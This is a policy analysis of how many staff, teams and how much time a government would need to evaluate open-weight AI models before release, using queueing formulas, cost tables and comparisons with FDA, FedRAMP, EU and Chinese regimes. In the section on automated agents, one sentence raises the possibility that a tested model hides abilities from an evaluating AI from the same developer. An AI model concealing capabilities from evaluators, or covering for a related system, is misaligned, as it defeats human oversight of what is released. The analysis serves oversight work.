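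METR's earlier tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that it expanded the set early in 2026, but that the larger set was already nearly too easy by the end of February. This made estimates much less precise. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to be of much use to a regulator.

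Longer tasks cost more to prepare. David Rein of METR explains in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that these tasks need people with more specialised expertise, who charge more and fail more often. If an evaluator wanted three successful human attempts at each of 50 tasks and paid $100 an hour, two-hour tasks would cost $30,000 and 27-hour tasks would cost $405,000. The 27-hour tasks would cost $810,000 if half the attempts failed after the same amount of work.

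Using fewer people saves money but makes the results less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the confidence intervals widen by 14% when they include uncertainty in human completion times. Counting failed human attempts raises the time horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single measurement. A mandate would depend on single measurements, because each decision would be about one model.

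Longer tasks also slow the testing. METR finds that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent four times as fast would need almost seven hours for a task that takes a person 27 hours, and a run that broke near the end would lose most of a working day.

Some of the new tasks have no automatic scoring. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So evaluators can automate parts of the work, but for now people still have to design good tests and mark the open-ended ones.

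Most of the cost of building tests is the same whether the evaluator uses them on one model or 100, so a narrow mandate costs less in total but more per model. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November estimated that each of its main lines of research could use about $5 million in 2026. If a government evaluator spent that much a year on developing tests, it would add $100,000 to the cost of each evaluation at 50 releases a year, and $500,000 at 10.

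The best open models trail the best closed ones, so an evaluator that tests both can save work by reusing tasks it built for the closed models. This only works if the tasks stay secret and open models remain behind.

### Estimates for a light and a full evaluation

The figures below are estimates. They assume a team of five at $5,000 per person per week, including overheads, and exclude the cost of developing new tests.

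| | Light evaluation | Full evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Work included | Existing benchmarks and agent tasks, repeated with refusals removed | The same, plus specialised retraining, expert red-teaming and a human trial |
| Team-weeks | 2–3 | 8–16 |
| Staff | $50,000–75,000 | $200,000–400,000 |
| Computing | $20,000–80,000 | $200,000–2 million |
| Outside experts | Up to $10,000 | $100,000–250,000 |
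| Human trial | None | $100,000–350,000 |
| Total | $70,000–165,000 | $600,000–3 million |

The time estimate for a light evaluation is the most certain of these figures, because it starts from METR's reported one to two weeks and adds time for testing the model without its safeguards. The computing estimate for a full evaluation is the least certain. Its upper end comes from the budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker, but an evaluator might learn enough with a tenth of that, or might need more for a larger model.

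Two teams working in parallel could finish a full evaluation in four to eight weeks, if specialists were available and participants for the human trial were recruited quickly. A light evaluation would fit within the 30 days of early access that the June executive order allows, but a full one would fit only if almost nothing went wrong.

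## When does a queue of models become a backlog?

A queue of models becomes a backlog when developers wait longer than the evaluator promised. This can happen even if the evaluator has enough teams for the year's work, because models arrive unevenly and some take longer to test than others. For 50 full evaluations a year, 12 teams would be just enough, but the average wait could eventually reach 22 weeks. With 14 teams, the average wait would stay under two weeks.

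### Utilisation

The arrival rate is the number of covered releases that developers submit per week. The service time is how many weeks one team needs to evaluate one model. Multiplying the two gives the offered load, which is the average number of teams the work would keep busy. Utilisation is the share of the teams' available time that incoming work takes up:

utilisation = arrival rate × service time ÷ number of teams

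If developers submit one model every two weeks and each takes one team four weeks to test, there is enough work to occupy two teams full-time. An evaluator with three teams then has a utilisation of 67%.

Utilisation has to stay below 100%, or the queue keeps growing because work arrives faster than the teams can finish it. The textbook appendix *C.1 Single Line Queueing Stations* also explains Little's formula, in which the average number of models waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. If one model arrives each week and five are usually waiting, the average wait is five weeks. An outsider who can count the queue can therefore estimate the delay.

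### Why waits rise before utilisation reaches 100%

If a model arrived exactly every six weeks and always took five weeks to test, one team could test every model without making any developer wait. In practice, two developers may launch in the same week, or a difficult model may occupy a team for months. The team can catch up only in later free weeks, because it can't save up earlier ones. At 95% utilisation a team has one free week in 20, so it needs about 20 weeks to recover from one extra week of work.

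For a single team with random arrivals and service times, the average wait is the average service time multiplied by utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation). If evaluations average six weeks, the average wait is six weeks at 50% utilisation, 24 weeks at 80%, 54 weeks at 90% and 114 weeks at 95%.

Models wait less at a larger evaluator, even at the same utilisation, because the next model can go to whichever team finishes first. At 90% utilisation, the average wait falls from 54 weeks with one team to about nine with five teams, four with 10 and less than two with 20. But an evaluator gets little of this benefit if every model needs the same few specialists. If it has 20 general teams and only one biology team, every model that needs biology testing must wait for that team.

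### A worked example

For illustration, suppose developers submit 60 covered releases a year at random times, and each takes one team an average of six weeks to evaluate, with some much quicker and a few much slower. The offered load is 60 × 6 ÷ 52, or 6.92 teams' worth of full-time work.

Six teams can finish 52 of the 60 models that arrive each year, so the queue grows by eight a year. After three years, about 24 models are waiting, and the next one to arrive waits about 24 weeks.

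Seven or more teams can keep up in the long run. Their average wait comes from the Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. It first gives the probability, C, that a new model finds every team busy:

C = B ÷ (A + B)

A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

B = (aᶜ/c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

average wait = C × s ÷ (c − a)

Here c is the number of teams, s is the average service time and a is the offered load. The notation n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 4! is 24. *M/M/c Queues and the Poisson Clumping Heuristic* (Finch, 2019) gives the same probability in a slightly different form.

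With eight teams, A is about 620 and B about 972, so C is 972 ÷ 1,592, or 0.61. The average wait is then 0.61 × 6 ÷ 1.08, or 3.4 weeks. The same calculation for other numbers of teams gives these long-run results:

| Teams | Utilisation | Models that have to wait | Average wait | Models that wait over four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 115% | Eventually all | Keeps growing | Eventually all |
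| 7 | 99% | 97% | 75 weeks | 92% |
| 8 | 87% | 61% | 3.4 weeks | 30% |
| 9 | 77% | 37% | 1.1 weeks | 9% |
| 10 | 69% | 21% | 0.4 weeks | 3% |

The 75-week average wait with seven teams would take decades to build up. Seven teams can finish almost exactly as many models as arrive, so the queue fluctuates by chance and lengthens only slowly. If the evaluator started with no queue, the average wait after ten years would be roughly 20 weeks. That is still far too long, but a new evaluator with seven teams could look adequately staffed for its first year or two.

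Developers might not wait that long. The Erlang C formula assumes that nobody leaves the queue, but Finch also gives a version in which customers leave when their patience runs out. If developers withdrew outdated models, the queue would shrink, but those models would never be published.

Whether eight teams have a backlog depends on how soon the evaluator promised to start testing. If it promised to start within four weeks, it would be late for 18 of the 60 models a year, even though the average wait is 3.4 weeks. With nine teams, it would be late for five or six.

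### Changing one input at a time

If each evaluation took ten weeks instead of six, there would be enough work to keep 11.5 teams busy full time. Eight teams would finish only about 42 models a year, and the queue would grow by 18 a year. The average wait would be 18.4 weeks with 12 teams and 4.0 weeks with 13.

If arrivals rose by half to 90 models a year and each evaluation still took six weeks, there would be enough work to occupy 10.4 teams full time. Eight teams would fall behind by about 21 models a year. With 11 teams, models would wait an average of 7.8 weeks, and with 12 they would wait 2.0 weeks. Those 12 teams would be just as busy as eight teams evaluating 60 models a year, but the wait would be shorter because there are more teams.

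Releases tend to cluster. A timeline of key open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists five from April to August 2025 and none in the next five months. The list is selective, so it may exaggerate the gap, but an evaluator that tested only the most important models would face a similar pattern.

A standard correction, which *C.3 Non-Markovian Queues and Approximations* sets out, multiplies the average wait by

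(v₁² + v₂²) ÷ 2

where v₁ measures how much the gaps between arrivals vary and v₂ how much service times vary. Each is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the worked example both equal 1, so the correction changes nothing. If clustering raised v₁² to 2, the multiplier would be 1.5. The average wait with eight teams would then rise from 3.4 weeks to 5.1.

More predictable evaluations would shorten the wait. If the standard deviation of service times were half the mean, the multiplier would be 0.625 and the wait would fall to an estimated 2.1 weeks. *Multiserver queues with general probability distributions* (2022) recommends using this multiplier for rough calculations that a simulation can then refine. *Modeling Tradeoffs between mobility, cost, and performance in Edge Computing* (2026) uses it only above 70% utilisation and says it is more accurate when the teams are busy.

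Clusters would be much larger if a mandate counted every upload separately, since each generation of Llama would then count as about 17 models. If each model took one team six weeks to evaluate, eight teams with no other work would finish 16 models in 12 weeks and the last in week 18.

### Estimates for real releases

The worked example falls within the range of estimates for real open-weight models, 10 to 300 evaluations a year. The table below uses the midpoints of the estimated service times, 2.5 weeks for a light evaluation and 12 weeks for a full one, and assumes random arrivals and service times.

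| Releases a year | Evaluation | Fewest teams that can keep up | Long-run average wait with that many | Teams needed for an average wait under two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Light | 1 | 2.3 weeks | 2 |
| 10 | Full | 3 | 10 weeks | 4 |
| 50 | Light | 3 | 2.7 weeks | 4 |
| 50 | Full | 12 | 22 weeks | 14 |
| 300 | Light | 15 | 3.6 weeks | 16 |
| 300 | Full | 70 | 14 weeks | 73 |

With five-person teams, the evaluator would need 70 people for 50 full evaluations a year and 365 people for 300. In every row, one to three extra teams are enough to bring the average wait below two weeks. Staffing costs depend mostly on the number of releases and the depth of testing, and preventing long waits adds relatively little.

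A mandate could be narrower still, covering only open models that score higher at release than every earlier open model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found 23 such models out of 324 in a tally to 17 June 2026, or about seven a year since 2023. Evaluating only those would create slightly less work than the lowest estimate here.

The service time is a bigger source of error than the queueing formula. If full evaluations took 16 weeks instead of 12, 50 releases a year would require more than 15 teams. An evaluator with 14 teams would fall behind by four or five models a year.

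### What waiting costs the developer

A leading open model may not lead for long. On 21 September 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro became the top open-weight model on the Intelligence Index, a combined test score from Artificial Analysis. It scored 46 (Franzen, 2026, *'Better than DeepSeek'*). On 23 October, Moonshot launched a hosted model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights by 4 November. If Moonshot kept its promise, MiMo's lead among downloadable models would have lasted at most 44 days, and a six-week evaluation would have taken up 42 of them.

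But if Moonshot had also had to wait six weeks, Xiaomi would have kept its full lead. Equal delays don't change the order in which rivals publish. Waits are unequal in the worked example with eight teams, where 39% of models start testing immediately and 30% wait more than four weeks, so luck could decide which of two rivals publishes first. The order matters because a few of the many competing open models get most of the use, as the newsletter Interconnects observes.

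Open models also compete with closed ones, which an open-weight mandate would not delay. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. A two-week wait and a 12-week evaluation would add 98 days, more than doubling that lag.

Until the evaluation is over, a developer can reduce its losses by selling access to a hosted version, but it may not have enough computing power to serve everyone. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand was too high. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. A university group with no hosting service would have no income and no users during the evaluation.

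Most open models never lead the field. People may choose them because they are small, cheap or good at a particular language, and a wait of a few weeks probably matters less for them.

### What a rushed evaluation costs the public

An overloaded evaluator can shorten the queue by testing less, and managers under pressure from developers would find that hard to resist. In the worked example with seven teams, cutting the average evaluation from six weeks to five would reduce the long-run average wait from 75 weeks to 2.2 weeks.

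Less testing makes it more likely that evaluators miss something dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described how GLM-5.3, an open model from August, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six Firefox releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Such an ability takes time to find, because testers have to set up realistic software and let the model work on it. The example doesn't show that a pre-release evaluation would have found the ability, or that anyone had rushed one.

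Suppose three of the 60 releases a year had a dangerous ability, and a rushed evaluation found 70% of such cases instead of 90%. The evaluator would then miss almost one a year instead of one every three years or so. These rates are assumptions, and the real effect would depend on what the evaluator cut. Repeating a standard benchmark might be safe to skip, but the attempt to retrain the model for misuse could be the most informative test.

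Delay also harms the public. Most models will probably turn out to be safe, and researchers, small companies and security teams have to wait for them. So it would be a mistake to make every evaluation as long as possible. It would also be a mistake to cut evaluations short whenever the queue grows. Extra teams let the evaluator avoid both.

### The case for spare capacity

At $5,000 per person per week, a team of five costs $1.3 million a year. In the worked example, adding a ninth team cuts the average wait by 2.3 weeks across 60 models, or about 140 weeks in total, at a cost of roughly $9,300 per week of delay avoided. A tenth team would cost about $33,000 per week avoided, because most of the waiting has already been eliminated.

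A week's delay to a leading model probably costs its developer far more than $9,300. If Xiaomi had spent $10 million on a model that led for 44 days, each week of the lead would have cost about $1.6 million. That figure overstates the loss from a week's delay, since a model is still useful after a better one appears. But the ninth team would be worth paying for even if the true loss were a fiftieth as large. The case for a tenth team is weaker, especially if many of the covered models are minor.

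With nine teams, on average about two would have no model to test, at a cost of $2.7 million a year, or $45,000 per release. Legislators might see this as waste and cut two teams. They could notice little harm at first, because a long queue takes time to build up.

The spare teams could build new tests between evaluations. Two spare teams could do roughly half of the $5 million of test development that an evaluator might need each year. Governments already do some of this work. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology unveiled a platform that grades models on data developers can't get elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October UK AISI published technical guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate models during training (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

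But spare time comes in irregular pieces, and a good test may take months to build. A team that must stop whenever three models arrive at once may never finish one. The evaluator would also have the least time for new tests when it is busiest, which may be when it sees the most capable models. It could assign one team to build tests permanently, but that team would no longer be spare capacity, and the evaluator would need to budget for it separately.

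## What could keep the queue short?

Screening models and reviewing them by family would shorten the queue most, because both reduce the number of full evaluations. Earlier submission, automation and outside laboratories help an evaluator finish the evaluations that remain. A legal deadline only determines what happens to a model still in the queue when the deadline passes. Governments have tried versions of these methods on drugs, medical devices, cloud services and chatbots, all of which are easier to withdraw than published weights.

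### Screening

A screening rule lowers the average service time by giving every covered release a short test and keeping the full evaluation for models that show a set level of dangerous capability. At 12 team-weeks each, full evaluations of 50 releases would take 600 team-weeks a year. If every release instead got a short test of 2.5 team-weeks, and ten went on to a full evaluation that reused the results, the total would be 220 team-weeks. Six teams could then keep the average wait to about a week and a half, whereas without screening it takes 14 teams to keep it under two weeks. The trigger has to be fairly strict, because six teams could not keep up if 20 models went on to a full evaluation.

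Developers also need to know in advance whether the trigger will apply to them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, where the government publishes technical limits but keeps its assessment methods secret. A limit on training computation could work the same way. De Mooy accepts it only as a first filter, because developers can structure training to stay below the limit, and cheap further training can add abilities without crossing it. For open weights, the filter should therefore include a capability test of the finished model.

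China already requires companies to file public-facing generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for a check before launch, and this system handles far more than 50 cases a year. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 446 services completed the national filing in 2025, or almost nine a week.

The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together the procedure from official documents and 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers. Companies start with an algorithm registration that is largely a formality. For public-facing products, the authorities then ask for a fuller filing, and the company gives officials test accounts to try the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC had passed these tests to outside agencies. If the results are unsatisfactory,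 the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again. Developers must also test their models themselves or have a third party do it, under a standard that ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes.

Even with two levels of scrutiny, the CAC struggled with the volume. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was considering limiting the thorough check to a smaller group of high-risk models. It had relaxed its security reviews of data exports in spring 2024, partly because it could not keep up with those either.

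Beijing officials said in February 2026 that the average filing time in the city had fallen from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If filings took two to four months nationally, Little's formula implies that between 75 and 150 services were in the process at any time in 2025.

China is a useful comparison because it reviews many models and can delay their launch, but its tests are quite different. They cover "content, discrimination, and other domestic Chinese concerns", according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. Asking a chatbot about forbidden subjects takes much less work than retraining a model to find out whether it can help make a weapon. The simpler check still takes two months, which suggests that 30 days may be too short for the harder one.

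### One review for a family of models

Family review, in which models launched together share one full evaluation, reduces the number of evaluations entering the queue. If ten developers publish 300 models a year in 50 launches, family review needs at least 12 teams, compared with 70 if each model is evaluated separately.

That leaves 250 other models. Light evaluations of all of them would take 625 team-weeks, slightly more than the 50 full evaluations. At half a team-week per model, automated checks would take 125 team-weeks. Family review therefore saves a lot of work only if evaluators spend very little time on each variant.

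China has a lighter process for applications that call a model already filed nationally. Developers register these applications with a local office, and 330 were registered in 2025. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor, says registration takes two to three months, compared with three to six for a full filing. The comparison with variants of open models is limited because these applications generally use the filed model unchanged, whereas each variant has different weights.

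Changes to existing products can take up much of a regulator's time. On 1 October 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a backlog of 2,866 applications for new generic drugs and 1,873 requests to change how a company made or sold an existing one, according to FDA's *Implementation of the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments of 2012*. The change requests were 40% of the total.

FedRAMP, the US government programme that checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies, has decided to stop requiring advance approval for many such changes. A software trade group complained in 2023 that approval of a significant change took four to 12 months. Under the new procedure, which was being tested in September 2025, a provider notifies its government customers and makes the change without waiting for approval (FedRAMP, 2025). An agency that objects can stop using the service.

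Nobody has that option with open weights, so an evaluator would need the notice before publication and a few days to demand a fuller test. The law could require that test whenever a variant had much more training than its parent model or scored much higher on dangerous tasks. A rule like this would have required a fuller test of DeepSeek's R1 even if V3 had already been fully reviewed.

### Submission in stages

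A developer could give evaluators an early version of a model while training continues. The evaluators could then get it running, connect it to their tools, prepare data for the retraining tests and recruit people for a human trial. If they did five of the 12 team-weeks of work before the final weights arrived, one team would need only seven more weeks.

Early submission does not reduce the total work, however, and may increase it, because the last stages of training can change a model enough to make early results useless. If repeated tests added two team-weeks per model, the long-run average wait with 14 teams would rise from under two weeks to about 22 weeks. Adding two teams would cut it to a little over two weeks. Early submission therefore works best when the evaluator has spare capacity. Its teams can do the preparation between other evaluations, since most of it has no fixed date.

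US officials have asked for nearly the opposite. At White House meetings in August 2026, they encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Sharing late makes the results more reliable but leaves all the work for the review period. It also shortens the time in which an unreleased model could leak from the government's computers. A leak would be especially awkward with an open-weight model because the weights would circulate before anyone had finished testing them.

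Helping developers prepare their submissions is cheaper and less risky. In the European Union, a medical device above the lowest risk levels needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent certifier designated by a national government. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* summarises a European Commission survey from August 2025. Among the bodies, 60% took 13 to 18 months to certify a manufacturer's quality system and product together, and another 29% took 19 to 24 months. On average, the bodies spent 58% of that time waiting for the manufacturer. Incomplete applications were the most common reason for refusal, at 39%.

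Extra certifiers can't shorten the time a manufacturer spends finding missing documents. Beijing's officials say one-to-one guidance for companies halved the city's filing time, though the scheme is their own. AI evaluators would probably gain less from such guidance than device certifiers, who mostly review documents. But slow answers from developers delay AI evaluations too, and a checklist before submission would cost almost nothing.

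### Automated tests and AI agents

Automation shortens the time each evaluation takes. Most of FedRAMP's improvement had other causes, although people often cite FedRAMP as proof of what automation can do.

In October 2024, nearly 90 cloud services were waiting for FedRAMP's final approval, and the programme planned to complete only 50 that year. Waits exceeded a year and sometimes approached two. By July 2025, FedRAMP had approved twice as many services as in the whole previous year, according to GSA (2025), the agency that runs it. Within twelve months, it had approved 144 services, cleared the backlog and cut the final review to under 30 days, on a smaller budget.

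FedRAMP approved 131 of the 144 services through its older, paper-based route. It moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, and its board narrowed the final review to checking that agencies had the information to judge the risk themselves, instead of trying to eliminate every risk. The new automated route, called 20x, produced the other 13 approvals from 27 submissions. A second 20x pilot opened in November 2025, delayed by a lapse in government funding, and FedRAMP granted the pilot's first approvals on 6 March 2026.

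The 30 days also cover only the last step. A provider first had to find an agency to sponsor its new service, and then expected the whole process to take two or three years. To reduce the remaining backlog, FedRAMP proposed a temporary route in 2026 that didn't require a sponsor, as Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* explains. An AI evaluator could likewise report short waits for full evaluations while models queued for the screening test.

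Software can check a cloud service well because reviewers know what to look for, such as whether the provider encrypts its data. Some tests of AI models are similarly well defined, such as fixed benchmarks, which an evaluator can automate and repeat on every variant. The testing platform that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) unveiled in July may eventually help, but NIST says its first tasks are in image analysis. Finding out what a determined attacker could do with a model is much more open-ended.

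AI agents can take on some of that work, and METR has used an AI model to search GPT-5's reasoning. But METR's time horizons, now as long as 27 hours, measure the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, and an agent that fails half the time isn't reliable enough to declare another model safe. METR's researchers also found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

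This evidence supports letting agents run tests, read transcripts and flag problems, while people design the tests and decide what the results mean. If agents did half the work of a 12-week evaluation and people spent one week checking it, fifty launches would occupy 6.7 teams instead of 11.5, though the specialists would still be a bottleneck.

Using agents to raise extra warnings is safer than using them to replace human checks. A false alarm wastes a few hours of a reviewer's time, but if an agent misses an ability, the model's weights can't be recalled once they are released. An agent may also miss what the tested model hides if the two come from the same developer or had similar training.

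### Deadlines

A deadline does not change how many models arrive or how long each takes to test. The law has to state whether the developer may publish once the deadline passes or must keep waiting.

De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which a model could be released by default. A government that wanted longer would have to name its legal authority and give written reasons. The argument draws on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in June under a review with no settled start date, grounds for extension or consequence if time ran out. Even the June order's 30 days do not limit the whole delay. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that they come before a period in which only trusted partners have the model.

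Release by default when the deadline passes stops a government from blocking a model by doing nothing. But if there are too few evaluators to finish in time, open weights would be released before the evaluation is complete and could not be recalled. Even the 90 days in the May draft would be enough for a 12-week evaluation only if it began in the first week. The developer would also have a reason to answer questions slowly, which the law could remove by stopping the clock whenever the evaluator is waiting for the developer.

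One of Bit Wise's interviewees said that a company in China can't really fail the filing, because it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may keep retrying and waiting for a long time. The government publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many are stuck.

For generic drugs, the FDA instead had a target to meet, with no automatic approval if it missed. By early 2012, the average review took 31 months, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *New Fees Made FDA Worse at Generic Drug Approvals, Says GPhA Chairman*. Congress introduced fees that October, and the FDA promised to take a first action on 90% of the backlog by September 2017.

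When the change took effect, companies had to pay a one-time fee of $17,434 for each application already waiting, and the FDA expected many to withdraw theirs. Instead, Citeline's *Backlog Backfire* reported, applications surged. A year later, about 2,800 were still in the backlog. The money did eventually help. *Generic Drug User Fees* (2017), by the congressional watchdog GAO, found that the fee money the FDA committed to its generic-drug programme rose from $121 million in fiscal year 2013 to $373 million in 2016, and that review times fell. The FDA met its target of acting on 90% of the backlog more than 15 months early, according to FDAnews' *CDER Takes Action on More Than 90 Percent of GDUFA Backlog*.

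However, the first action was often not an approval. Of the 2,030 applications submitted between 2015 and 2017, the FDA approved only 12% in the first round of review, according to a later GAO study reported by Pharmaceutical Technology (2019). Many applications were incomplete or had quality problems. Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Approves More Generic Drugs, but Competition Still Lags* (2019) counted 2,700 approvals in the first five years of fees, 17% more than in the previous five, but found no significant fall in the median approval time. The GAO and Pew findings are consistent if each round became faster but most drugs needed several rounds.

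A target for AI evaluation should therefore count finished evaluations, since an agency can meet a target for first responses by sending out questions. The generic-drug case also shows that a new regime can start with a rush, and AI developers would have a strong reason to publish their weights before a mandate took effect. AI evaluators would have a harder job than generic-drug reviewers, who can compare each drug with the known product it copies. AI evaluators would also need to clear a backlog faster, since nearly four years would be far too slow for AI models.

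The two kinds of deadline can work together. Release by default is reasonable for a model that the screening test has cleared, because the remaining risk is small. A model that the test has flagged should wait for its full evaluation, and each extension should be limited and justified in writing. Irreversible releases by default would then happen only with the models least likely to cause harm. Reviewers would also face less of the pressure to rush that critics see in PDUFA's deadlines for drugs.

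### Outside laboratories

Contracting evaluation work out adds teams, but the EU's experience with medical devices suggests that adding them is slow. The EU relies on outside certifiers, called notified bodies, to assess devices. New rules required governments to designate these bodies again, and only 18 had been redesignated by 2020. The number reached 42 in 2023, according to *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the certifiers' trade association.

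A long queue formed anyway. By February 2025, manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications, and notified bodies had issued 12,177 certificates and rejected 650 applications, according to ECA Academy's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. That leaves 55% of applications with neither result, though manufacturers may have withdrawn some.

Capacity also grows more slowly than the number of certifiers. Of the 41 Team-NB members at the end of 2025, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates and 33 had each issued fewer than 300. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* gives totals of 5,727, 11,292 and 16,453 for successive years. If these are running totals, as the ECA Academy's figure suggests, members issued about 5,600 certificates in 2024 and 5,200 in 2025, so output did not grow. A study for the Commission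 found that more than half of device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the rules. AI developers might similarly stop publishing small or specialised models.

The number of AI evaluations would be tiny by comparison, and a few good laboratories might be enough. But they would recruit from the same small group of biology and hacking specialists as the government, and contracting adds capacity only if it brings in people the evaluator couldn't have hired. Some of those people may be near the developers. For example, AI Safety in China reports that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, including for their ability to write malware.

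The government also has to check what the laboratories send back. FedRAMP has long used private assessors to test cloud services, and its queue formed at the government's final review. Suppose laboratories did all 50 evaluations each year and an official team needed an average of one week to check each. One team would be busy 96% of the time, and the long-run average wait for a check to start would be 25 weeks. With two teams, the wait would be about two days.

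### Would lighter review miss dangerous models?

The main objection to screening is that a short test will clear some models that a full evaluation would have caught. Suppose again that three launches a year have a dangerous ability and that a full evaluation finds 90% of them. Fully evaluating every launch would then miss about one every three years. If a screening test sent only 90% of the dangerous models on to full evaluation, the system would miss about one every 21 months. FedRAMP could accept a lighter review partly because agencies keep monitoring a cloud service after approval, but open weights cannot be recalled after release.

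The comparison changes if the budget covers only six teams. If they evaluated all 50 launches, they could spend only about six weeks on each. If these rushed evaluations found 70% of dangerous abilities, screening would do better as long as it sent on at least 78% of the dangerous models for full evaluation. So the objection is strongest where a government would otherwise pay for 14 teams, and much weaker where it would pay for six with or without screening.

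An evaluator would still need to know how well its screening test worked. It could try the test on models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous, as OpenAI's did with gpt-oss, and see how many it flags. This would be better than giving full evaluations to a random tenth of the cleared models, because dangerous models are so rare in this example that the sample would catch one about every 37 years. Evaluators could also set a low threshold for sending models to full evaluation. Each extra model sent on would take 9.5 team-weeks, or about $240,000 in staff time.

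Neither precaution helps much with a new kind of danger. A test built around last year's abilities might have missed GLM-5.3's skill at attacking Firefox, and would probably miss the same skill in rival models. The best protection is to give a full evaluation to any open model that scores higher than every earlier one, whatever the screening test shows. With about seven such models a year, three of the ten full evaluations would be left for models that the screening test flags.

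## Can a government hire and keep enough evaluators?

A government can probably hire enough evaluators for a narrow mandate. The UK has built a team of more than 100 technical staff, but it had to relax its usual rules on hiring and pay. The US has mostly kept its pay limits, and CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Fully evaluating 50 releases a year would take about 70 people, and screening would reduce that to about 30.

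### Pay in government and at AI companies

Most salaried US federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. The most CAISI offers is about the same. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 advertisement for an AI research scientist, listed that exact maximum. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* listed a slightly higher one two months later.

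AI companies pay several times as much as the government. New PhDs often get twice the federal pay cap and senior researchers at least five times, according to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy non-profit. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, takes its company pay figures from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay. Company packages often include shares, which can lose value, so the gap in cash pay is smaller than the gap in total pay.

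| Employer and post | Pay per year |
|---|---|
| CAISSI, frontier assessment (February 2026) | $121,785–197,200 |
| UK AISI, red team (September 2026) | £65,000–145,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute, two-year post (June 2026) | £45,505–51,465 |
| AI company, new PhD | About $390,000 |
| AI company, median software engineer | Over $500,000 |
| AI company, senior researcher | $976,000 or more |

UK AISI pays above the normal civil-service scale by adding a "technical allowance". The top level in its *Misuse Red Team* job advertisement has a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395. The total is about $190,000 at an assumed $1.30 to the pound, slightly less than CAISI's maximum. The UK has evidently recruited a large team without matching what AI companies pay, though London salaries are generally lower than San Francisco's.

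Non-profits don't always pay more than governments. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research charity, offered less than UK AISI's lowest pay level for a post that required eligibility for very strict security vetting. METR, another non-profit, has no civil-service pay cap but still lacks the capacity to measure every model, so freedom to set salaries doesn't guarantee enough evaluators.

### What slows hiring

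CAISI employs only US citizens and expects them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. These requirements exclude many of the few people with the right skills. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page.

Requiring security clearances narrows the pool of candidates further. For one cyber post, NIST accepted only people who already held a clearance for top-secret and specially restricted intelligence. This probably excludes most researchers at AI companies, but it avoids the wait for vetting, which can be a serious problem. In September 2026, the US cyber agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). In the UK, the middle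 levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence, and the strictest level usually requires ten.

An evaluator can reduce the delay by separating classified work from the rest. Checking whether a model could reveal a classified weapon design requires classified information, but running public benchmarks and training a model to stop refusing requests do not. NIST listed no clearance requirement for a post on CAISI's agent-security team, so the centre already makes this distinction to some extent.

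Normal federal hiring also requires managers to rank candidates under rigid rules. "Direct-hire authority" lets an agency skip the ranking when there is a severe shortage of candidates, and the US government has approved it for technical AI roles through 2028. CAISI has used it for its cyber and agent-security teams. The America First Policy Institute concludes that this authority makes it easier to choose candidates, but that attracting them is the harder problem.

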